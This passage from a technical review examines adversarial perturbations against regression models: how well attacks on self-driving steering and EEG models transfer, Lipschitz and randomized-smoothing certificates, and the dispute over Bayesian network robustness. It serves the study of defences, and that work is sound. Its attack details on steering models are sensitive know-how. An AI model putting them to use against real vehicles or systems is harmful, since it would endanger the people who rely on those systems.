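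The universal attack stopped improving at a budget of about 2. Wu and colleagues attribute this to stronger perturbations raising the output for some images and lowering it for others. That can't be the whole explanation, because the table counts changes in either direction. The effect also fell from 0.129 to 0.113 when the budget rose from 2 to 4, even though the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. The search is a more likely cause, because it ignores every frame on which the steering already has the desired sign.

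In *UniAda*, by contrast, universal perturbations did better than image-specific ones. On seven simulated videos, its universal attack moved the steering of the CILRS model by 29.2° on average, compared with 16.6° for the image-specific Perturbation Attack and 1.0° for FGSM, all with the same budget. The best possible image-specific perturbations must do at least as well as the universal one, since an attacker could add the universal perturbation to every frame. The comparison therefore ranks the search methods rather than the two kinds of perturbation. The experiments also fit and test each perturbation on the same 18 to 66 frames of a single scene, so they don't show whether it would work on another road.

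Deng and colleagues found that a universal attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of images for all three of their steering models, more often than its image-specific version. But the universal perturbations distorted the images more, so this comparison doesn't show that they work better at equal distortion.

### Errors in a chosen direction

Causing an error of either sign is easier than making a car turn right. Suppose a transferred perturbation has cosines of 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4 with the target's gradients at four inputs, where the gradients are equally long and a positive cosine means a shift to the right. The average absolute shift is 25% of the white-box effect, but the average shift to the right is zero. A white-box attacker avoids this problem by using the gradient to choose the sign. If a model has several outputs and the attacker wants a particular combination of changes, the perturbation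 must also move the outputs in the right proportions.

Classifiers show a similar pattern. According to *Adversarial Examples*, perturbations designed to cause any wrong label transfer much better than targeted ones, which are designed to cause a chosen label. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), another survey, describes a large study in which targeted perturbations did not transfer between network architectures at all.

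Decision boundaries may help untargeted attacks on classifiers transfer. *Adversarial Examples* cites Tramèr and colleagues' finding that an input is usually further from a model's boundary than two models' boundaries are from each other. A perturbation that crosses one boundary therefore often crosses the other, or would if it were slightly longer. In regression, by contrast, the size of the output shift that transfers always matters.

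### Brain signals: perturbations that transferred

Meng and colleagues tested whether their attack, designed to raise a model's output by at least a chosen amount, transfers between two regression models that take electroencephalograms (EEG), recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, as input. One task was to estimate the drowsiness of 15 people during a driving experiment, with about 1,000 recordings per person from 32 channels. The other was to predict how quickly 17 people would respond to a visual signal, with 465 to 843 recordings per person from 64 channels.

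For each channel, they computed the average signal power in two frequency bands, 4–7 Hz and 7–13 Hz. They fed these averages into either ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) or a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. They trained and tested the models on the same person, or trained them on everyone else and tested them on a new person.

They used the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack and an iterative attack that takes up to about 25 signed gradient steps of 0.001. Both tried to raise the output by 0.2. These are the white-box results for the neural network:

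| | Drowsiness, same person | Drowsiness, new person | Reaction time, same person | Reaction time, new person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error before the attack | 0.136 | 0.212 | 0.145 | 0.243 |
| Carlini–Wagner: success rate | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner: $L_2$ length | 0.59 | 0.40 | 3.70 | 0.53 |
| Signed steps: success rate | 99.5% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Signed steps: $L_2$ length | 1.73 | 1.34 | 7.84 | 2.31 |

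Attacks on ridge regression succeeded about as often. The Carlini–Wagner attack took more computation but needed much shorter perturbations, and it raised the average output by almost exactly 0.2. Signed steps overshot, with increases of 0.22 to 0.26. (The tests on a new person are not transfer tests, because the attacker still computed a separate perturbation for each recording.)

Meng and colleagues tested transfer only on the reaction-time task, with training and test data from the same person. They tested ridge regression with perturbations computed on the neural network, and vice versa. In both directions, the transferred perturbations changed the outputs less than white-box ones did, but the changes were still large. They plotted the outputs but reported no success rates.

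The lengths of the perturbations suggest how well an attack on the neural network would carry over to ridge regression. To raise the output by 0.2, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a perturbation of length 6.75 on ridge regression and 3.70 on the network. If both models are nearly linear, the gradient of ridge regression is therefore about 55% as long as the network's. Even if the gradients were perfectly aligned, a perturbation computed on the network would raise the output of ridge regression by only about 0.11. That is a substantial change, but it would count as a complete failure at the threshold of 0.2.

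### Steering models: perturbations that mostly failed

Deng and colleagues, by contrast, found that perturbations rarely carried over between models. They attacked three steering models, Epoch, NVIDIA and VGG16, and tested each perturbation on the other two. The average success rate fell from about 98% on the attacked model to 4% on the others.

The test covered three attacks. One uses gradients to build a universal perturbation. The other two use AdvGAN, which trains a generator network, in one case to produce a separate perturbation for each image and in the other to produce a universal one. The test left out image-specific gradient attacks because they need the target model's gradients while the car is driving, so it doesn't show how well perturbations from those attacks would transfer.

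The threshold of 0.3 is again important, because the attacks were built to move the original model by about that much. Deng and colleagues give the outputs for one example image attacked on Epoch, from which we can calculate how much of each shift would have to carry over to count as a success:

| Attack | Shift on the original model | Share that must carry over | Average success on other models |
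|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, gradient-based | 0.72 | 42% | 8.7% |
| Universal AdvGAN | 0.51 | 59% | 3.7% |
| Image-specific AdvGAN | 0.41 | 74% | 0.7% |

The attacks that overshot the most also transferred best. One image can't establish this pattern, but it suggests that part of the failure to transfer comes from how the experiment counts successes. Transferred shifts of 0.1 or 0.2 could be common in these data without appearing in the success rates.

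The highest transfer rate was 30.0%, for gradient-based universal perturbations computed on VGG16 and tested on NVIDIA, compared with 2.6% in the opposite direction. Deng and colleagues suggest that perturbations from more complex networks transfer better, but gradient size could also explain the difference. With a fixed budget, iterative FGSM succeeded on 59% of images against Epoch, 32% against NVIDIA and 16% against VGG16, which suggests that VGG16 has the smallest gradients. If so, the alignment rule predicts better transfer from VGG16 to NVIDIA than the reverse. The rule's predictions hold for all three pairs of models under the gradient-based universal attack, but both AdvGAN attacks transferred slightly better from NVIDIA to VGG16.

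The AdvGAN perturbations looked like lane markings, so Deng and colleagues infer that the generator had learned which features matter for steering. However, the image-specific AdvGAN perturbations transferred worst of all, when they should have transferred well if the three models relied on lane markings in the same way.

*UniAda* tested two more closely related models, CILR and CILRS. CILRS is a version of the CILR steering model with an extra part that predicts speed, and both learned from the same 10 hours of simulated driving. Perturbations computed on CILRS still had only a weak effect on CILR. The universal attack usually transferred better than the image-specific one. Averaging over many frames should improve transfer, but the universal attack was also stronger on CILRS itself.

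### What could explain the difference

Deng and colleagues hypothesize that different regression models fit different hyperplanes to the data, whereas classifiers for the same task learn similar boundaries. This explanation is incomplete, because classifiers can also differ in directions that the data do not constrain.

Shared training data can't be the deciding factor, because the three steering models of Deng and colleagues all learned from the same frames, and so did CILR and CILRS. Similar architecture doesn't explain the difference either, since CILR and CILRS are nearly the same network, while ridge regression and a neural network are quite different.

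The brain-signal models also shared fixed preprocessing, which reduced each EEG signal to two power values for each of 64 channels, or 128 numbers in all. The attacks perturbed the signal before this step. The signed-step attack could change each number in the signal by at most 0.03, so a perturbation of length 7.84 must cover at least 68,000 numbers. Because of the shared preprocessing, both models' gradients with respect to the signal are combinations of the same 128 patterns. If these patterns are perpendicular and equally long, even unrelated weights would typically give the two gradients a cosine of about 0.09, compared with 0.004 for unrelated directions among 68,000 numbers.

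A frequency analysis by Meng and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Most of the perturbations' energy lay between 3 and 10 Hz, a range that largely overlaps with the frequency bands the models use. A steering network, by contrast, learns its own features from the pixels, so two networks can be sensitive to different fine patterns. Giving two neural networks the raw EEG signals and measuring transfer again could test the explanation.

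The evidence from posterior estimators is more indirect. Gloeckler and colleagues found that their networks had different weak spots and concluded that the attacks target the specific network. Their ensemble, which averages the posterior densities of ten networks, complicates this conclusion. If all ten networks roughly agree on the clean data and a perturbation leaves one of them unaffected, the averaged density keeps at least a tenth of its original value everywhere, so the KL divergence can't exceed $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats.

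The ensemble was nevertheless about as easy to attack as a single network. Wherever the divergence was larger than 2.3 nats, one perturbation must have moved all ten posteriors. The networks may share some weak directions, but the attacker also had access to all ten and may have combined ten separate perturbations into one. Even if the ten directions were unrelated, the combined perturbation would still put about 32% of the budget in each network's weakest direction. Computing the perturbation on nine networks and trying it on the tenth would test directly whether they share weak directions.

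### Recent tests

There is very little evidence on transfer between regression models. In classification, researchers have tested transfer between neural networks, linear models and decision trees, and *Transfer Attacks Revisited* extends the tests to commercial online services. The regression experiments above cover one pair of EEG models and four pairs of steering models. None of these experiments includes the cosine between the models' gradients, which anyone with both models could easily compute.

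Work from 2025 and 2026 has added little. *GENADA* (2026) trains a generator to produce transferable perturbations for time series, but it targets classifiers. Zhang and colleagues attacked each of their six forecasting models separately. The steering results in *UniAda* date from 2024, although a version of the paper appeared online in 2026.

The weather experiments by Ueyama and colleagues are an exception because they tested perturbations computed on GenCast against a second model, GraphCast. Their guided perturbations carried over slightly better than those from the ordinary attack. This fits the idea that more plausible perturbations keep more of the component that models share, but the published test covers only three cases.

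## What attacks and guarantees can prove

When a perturbation computed on one steering model fails on another, a different perturbation of the same size may still succeed. White-box attacks have the same limitation. Let $D_\varepsilon(x)$ again be the largest shift in the output that any perturbation within the budget can cause. If an attack finds a perturbation $\delta$, and a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget can shift the output by more than $U$, then

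$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\ \le\ D_\varepsilon(x)\ \le\ U .$$

A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case. A failed attack gives a lower bound close to zero, which holds for fragile and robust models alike. The upper bound $U$ is a certificate that covers all perturbations within the budget, including untested ones.

Suppose an attack shifts a house's valuation by £20,000 and a certificate limits the shift to £70,000. The model is unsafe for a lender who can tolerate a shift of only £10,000 and safe for one who can tolerate £80,000. A lender who can tolerate £50,000 needs a stronger attack or a tighter certificate to find out whether the model is safe.

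### Hidden gradients

A defence can defeat gradient attacks without making the output more stable. Take the model $f(x)=3x$ and round its output to the nearest whole number. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, including at $x=1$, so PGD never leaves its starting point. Yet raising $x$ from 1 to 1.4 still changes the output from 3 to 4. An attacker who knows about the rounding can differentiate the unrounded model instead.

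Gradients can also disappear by accident, because of a model's design or a bug in the test. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) recommends several checks. The evaluator should monitor the gradient during the attack to make sure it doesn't shrink to zero. A larger budget should eventually break the model, and if it doesn't, the attack may be at fault. If the model makes random draws, the evaluator can fix them and attack the resulting deterministic model.

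Regression allows a further check because the measured shift should never fall as the attack's budget grows. The universal steering attack by Wu and colleagues failed this check.

### The Lipschitz bound

The simplest certificate for a continuous output uses a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every input and perturbation. With an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the output can then move by at most $L\varepsilon$. For a linear model, $L$ is the length of the weight vector and the bound is exact.

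A neural network alternates matrices with functions such as ReLU, which never increase the distance between two points. Multiplying the largest singular values of all the matrices therefore gives a valid $L$, but often a very loose one. Consider two layers with no ReLU between them:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each of the two layers has a largest singular value of about 3, so the product gives a Lipschitz bound of $L=9$. Together they compute $0.3x_1+0.3x_2$, whose true Lipschitz constant is 0.42. The bound is 21 times too large because the second layer shrinks almost to zero the direction that the first layer stretches most.

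Each additional layer can add another mismatch of this kind. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) notes that such methods scale poorly to deep networks and usually need access to the weights.

### Median smoothing

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a certificate that works for any model and doesn't need its weights. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the input, runs the model on many noisy copies and reports the median output.

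The proof relies on a property of Gaussian noise. Suppose the noisy copies of $x$ fall in some set $A$ with probability $p$. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The probability of $A$ drops most if $A$ has a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards it from inside. Even then, the new probability is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

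where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is below $z$. For any other set, the new probability is at least this large.

Let $q$ be the 69th percentile of the model's outputs on noisy copies of $x$, and let $A$ be the set of inputs whose output is at most $q$. Then the probability $p$ of $A$ is about 0.69, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 0.5. If the perturbation is at most half the noise's standard deviation, the new probability of $A$ is at least $\Phi(0.5-0.5) = 1/2$. At least half of the outputs on noisy copies of the perturbed input are therefore no larger than $q$, so the new median can't exceed the old 69th percentile. By the same argument in the other direction, it can't fall below the old 31st percentile.

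Other budgets give other percentiles:

| Perturbation divided by noise | The new median lies between the old |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40th and 60th percentiles |
| 0.5 | 31st and 69th |
| 1 | 16th and 84th |
| 2 | 2nd and 98th |

If the noisy valuations of a house have a median of £480,000, and their 31st and 69th percentiles are about £470,000 and £495,000, no perturbation of up to half the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ can move the reported median out of that range. For a linear model with weights $w$, the noisy outputs have a standard deviation of $\sigma\|w\|_2$, so the limits for a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ are $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ above and below the original output. The certificate is exact in this case because an attacker can reach both limits.

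Reporting the mean instead of the median gives a weaker guarantee. A few extreme outputs can move a mean a long way, so the standard certificate for it depends on the range of possible outputs and gives no bound if that range is unlimited. Suppose valuations can run from zero to £1 million and the mean is £500,000. For a perturbation half the size of the noise's standard deviation, the certificate guarantees only that the mean stays between £309,000 and £691,000, even if every noisy copy produced exactly £500,000.

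Chiang and colleagues applied median smoothing to object detectors, treating the corners of each box as regression outputs. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 and an $L_2$ budget of 0.36, an attack could move each smoothed coordinate only between about the 7th and 93rd percentiles of its values under noise. They estimated these limits from 2,000 noisy copies of each image, then widened the limits slightly to have 99.999% confidence in each one despite sampling error.

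The detector's average precision, which measures both missed objects and false detections, was 49% without smoothing and 32% with it. The guaranteed average precision under attack was only about 4%. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector with 20 PGD steps, its recall (the share of objects found) fell by 1.1%. They conclude that the guarantee is probably quite loose. A weak attack could also explain part of the gap, because each step estimated the gradient from only five noisy copies.

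The certificate covers only the smoothed model. The original network is as vulnerable to attack as before, and each certified prediction requires running it thousands of times.

### Later certificates for regression

Smoothing has since spread to other regression tasks. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) builds on median smoothing for image-quality scores, and *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) uses averaging for predicted paths.

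Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, introduced a probabilistic certificate. The user chooses a range of acceptable outputs and a probability $P$ with which the output must stay in it. If a share $p_A$ of the noisy outputs is acceptable before the attack, the share stays above $P$ for every perturbation shorter than

$$\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(P)\big).$$

With $p_A=0.99$ and $P=0.9$, this radius is $1.04\sigma$. The formula comes from the same property of Gaussian noise as the median certificate.

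Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) then combined this idea with a trimmed mean in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*. They sort the $n$ noisy outputs, discard a share $\alpha$ at each end and average the rest. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the ordinary mean, and values close to one half give the median. If the number of unacceptable outputs is no larger than the number discarded at each end, the remaining outputs are all within the acceptable range, and so is their average.

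In their example, 90% of the noisy outputs are acceptable and $n$ is 50. Discarding the lowest and highest fifths makes the trimmed mean acceptable with a probability of at least 99%. Without trimming or a limit on the outputs, a single bad value can make the mean unacceptable, so the mean is guaranteed to be acceptable only when all 50 outputs are, which has a probability of $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%.

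These certificates cover perturbations measured in $L_2$. Converting the radius to $L_\infty$ means dividing it by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so that the whole box of allowed perturbations fits inside the certified ball. For a steering image with 49,152 inputs, an $L_2$ radius of 0.36 becomes an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.0016, which is less than half a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255.

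Zhang and Frank point out two further weaknesses of α-smoothing. Its certificate guarantees that the smoothed output stays near the original model's output, although users see only the smoothed one. The certificate also depends only on how many noisy outputs are acceptable, not on how the output changes around the input.

#### Using the variance and the gradient

Zhang and Frank return to the mean $g(x)$ of the noisy outputs, but bound its shift with their variance $C$. Moving the input by $\delta$ changes the probability density of each noisy copy by some ratio $r$, so

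$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+G)-g(x))(r-1)\big]\le\sqrt{C}\,\sqrt{e^{\|\delta\|_2^2/\sigma^2}-1}.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the last factor is the standard deviation of $r$. This bound needs no limit on the outputs, but it allows for the possibility that all the variance comes from a slope in the direction of the attack. The gradient of $g$ shows how much of it really does. If $\gamma$ is the gradient's length, a perturbation of length $R$ can shift the output by at most

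$$R\gamma+\sqrt{C-\sigma^2\gamma^2}\;\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1-R^2/\sigma^2}.$$

A linear model has $C=\sigma^2\gamma^2$, so the second term vanishes and the bound is exact. With $\sigma=1$, $C=1$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $R=0.5$, the bound is 0.23, compared with 0.53 from the variance alone.

Another version of the certificate also uses the mean and the range of possible outputs. In one test, a network estimated the angle of a rotated handwritten digit, and the certificate had to guarantee that the output stayed within 10°. For 100 digits, the average certified radius was 0.210, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing. For 95 of them, the estimate was correct to within 10° and the radius was at least 0.15, equivalent to an average change of about 0.005 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

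For a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the average radii were 2.15 and 0.82 with a tolerance of six years. A large radius doesn't imply an accurate estimate. The noise in this test had a standard deviation of 0.75 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, which hides much of a face. A model that gave everyone the same age would also have an unlimited radius.

Zhang and Frank also measured the gap between attack and certificate on the digits. With the output tolerance fixed, the certificate gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest harmful perturbation, and PGD gives an upper bound. At a noise level of 0.5, PGD's perturbations were on average 3.4 times as long as the certified radius. That average excludes 18 of the 100 digits, for which PGD found no harmful perturbation up to a length of 5, so the typical gap is wider.

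On two of the 100 digits, PGD succeeded inside the certified radius, once at 39% of it. A strict proof would rule this out, but Zhang and Frank estimate the variance and the gradient from random samples. Their error margins are exact only for infinitely many samples, so a small share of their certificates can be wrong. Two failures are within the 5% they expected, but a user can't tell which certificates are wrong.

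### The dispute over Bayesian neural networks

Smoothing averages a network's outputs over noisy inputs. A Bayesian neural network instead averages the predictions of many networks, whose weights are drawn from a posterior distribution given the training data. Some researchers have argued that this averaging makes Bayesian networks robust without any special defence.

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) considers data that lie on a flat subspace of the input space, such as a line in a plane. It proves, first for regression and then for classification, that the gradient of the average prediction has no component perpendicular to the subspace if the networks are infinitely wide and the posterior is exact. Individual networks can still be steep in those directions, but their gradients cancel in the average.

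Infinitely wide Bayesian networks behave like Gaussian processes, whose average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the input and the training points. A common measure of similarity is $e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\ell^2}$, where $\ell$ sets the scale. Moving a distance $h$ perpendicular to the subspace adds $h^2$ to every squared distance, so the whole prediction $\bar f$ shrinks by one factor:

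$$\bar f(x+hv)=e^{-h^2/2\ell^2}\,\bar f(x),$$

where $v$ is a perpendicular direction of length 1. The slope at $h=0$ is zero. A prediction of 100 falls only to 99.5 at $h=0.1\ell$, so in this case the zero gradient reflects real stability against small perturbations. At $h=\ell$ it falls to 61, and an attack that started from a random nearby point could find that decline.

Bortolussi and colleagues checked the regression result on data along a line in a plane. With 512 hidden units, the average gradient perpendicular to the line was between 0.013 and 0.048 for Bayesian networks, depending on the assumed noise, and 0.123 for an ordinary network. They measured only gradients in this experiment and ran attacks only on image classifiers, where the Bayesian networks looked much more robust than ordinary ones.

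Feng and colleagues re-examined the code behind these attacks and an earlier version of the work, and found three errors:

- The code applied softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, twice. With ten classes, this confines the loss to between 1.46 and 2.46.
- Very large class scores caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many images.
- The attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, although it should have used the gradient of the loss of the average prediction.

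After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, accuracy under PGD on handwritten digits fell from a reported 97% to 2% for networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate way to sample the posterior. It fell from 94% to 0.1% for networks that used an approximation that needs less computation. They also trained their own Bayesian classifiers with four methods on three image datasets. PGD reduced the accuracy of every classifier to below 7%, about the same as for ordinary networks.

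The error in averaging matters for regression too. With squared error, the average loss over the networks is

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[(f_w(x)-y)^2\big]=\big(\bar f(x)-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_w\big(f_w(x)\big).$$

An attacker who maximises it may use part of the budget to make the networks disagree, which doesn't move their average.

Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments that seemed to confirm the theorem in practice, but not the theorem itself. Real networks have finite width and approximate posteriors, and real data rarely lie on a flat subspace. They tested only classification, so it remains open how a practical Bayesian network for regression would fare.

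### Attacks and defences in Bayesian regression

In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) trained Bayesian networks to predict wine quality and the energy efficiency of buildings, then attacked them with an $L_2$ budget of 2. Without a defence, 50 PGD steps raised the root mean square error on the wine data from 0.75 to 15.19, so averaging over weights gave this network no useful protection.

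Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model for one particular attack. Arce and colleagues instead assume that the defender is uncertain about the attack, and describe it by a probability distribution over the altered input $x'$, which can depend on the original input $x$ and the weights $\theta$. During training, the model has to predict the answer $y$ from altered inputs:

$$p(y\mid x,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x,\theta)}\big[p(y\mid x',\theta)\big].$$

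Adversarial training is the special case with one attack, assumed with certainty, and one set of weights. In one version of the defence, the attack distribution is a mixture of known attacks. In another, a second neural network learns to generate the attacks, and half of each training batch stays clean. A third defence, purification, does not change training. For each new input, it identifies the training examples that an attacker could have turned into that input and averages the predictions for them.

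The table gives the typical errors. PGD+ spends half of its 50 steps on the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction.

| Defence | Wine: clean | Wine: PGD | Wine: PGD+ | Energy: clean | Energy: PGD | Energy: PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 15.19 | 22.47 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 9.73 |
| Adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 8.60 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 8.59 |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 4.69 |
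| Learned attacker | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 5.91 |
| Purification | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 2.96 | 3.19 | 3.17 |

Training against a learned attacker worked best on wine, where the error rose only from 0.79 to 0.96 under the stronger attack. It also kept the predicted distributions reasonable. Under PGD+, the average negative log-likelihood rose from 1.22 to 1.40 with this defence and from 1.16 to 317 without a defence, which means the undefended network was confident in its wrong answers.

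The wine figures make both the attack and the defence look more impressive than they are. Tasters score wine from 0 to 10, so an error of 15 means many predictions fell outside that range, and clipping them to it would have prevented most of the damage. The scores in this public data set also vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9 depending on which wines are included. If the errors are in score points, a model that always predicted the average would do about as well as the best defence under attack, and only slightly worse when there is no attack.

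All the errors measured under attack are lower bounds on the worst-case error. PGD+ increased the undefended model's error on the wine data 1.5 times as much as plain PGD did with the same number of steps, so testing with PGD alone would have underestimated the worst case. With purification, the error on the wine data was slightly lower under PGD+ than on clean inputs. The difference is within the variation between test sets, but an attack that does no better than leaving the input alone is weak evidence of robustness. The same caution applies to the stability penalty, hybrid training and the Fisher penalty, which have been tested only with attacks and have no certificates.

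### Attackers outside the threat model

A certificate holds only for the perturbations assumed in deriving it. Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein warn that these may not match a real attacker's strategy. For example, Machiraju and Balasubramanian's adversarial fog changed pixels by about 55 brightness levels. In a 64 × 64 colour image, the size used for the age estimates, that is an $L_2$ length of about 24, eleven times the average certified radius.

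The usual norms suit images better than tables, which need a budget that measures each feature on its own scale, like the one that Gupta and colleagues used. As *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains, equal Gaussian noise on every input certifies only a round ball, so researchers have developed versions with unequal noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 m² for floor area and 0.5 km for the distance to the station. The median certificate at half the noise's standard deviation then covers

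$$\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\delta_{\text{area}}}{10}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\delta_{\text{distance}}}{0.5}\Big)^2}\le0.5 ,$$

which allows a lie of 5 m² or of 250 m, or a mixture of smaller ones. A seller who understates the distance by 3 km is far outside this region. Covering that lie would take noise of 6 km on the distance, and the model could then hardly use the distance at all.

Categorical inputs are even harder to handle. If a flight model represents three airlines as (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), Gaussian noise might turn the first into (0.8, 0.3, −0.1), which doesn't represent any airline. *RS-Reg* mentions extensions of smoothing to discrete inputs, but those are for classifiers.

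White-box tests can also overstate the danger from an attacker who lacks the weights. Bortolussi and colleagues found that ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from queries, did less damage to their Bayesian classifiers than to ordinary ones. A flat or rounded output hides the gradient from this attack as well, because two nearby queries return the same answer. A perturbation transferred from a substitute model avoids this problem, but a certificate also covers any such perturbation within the budget.
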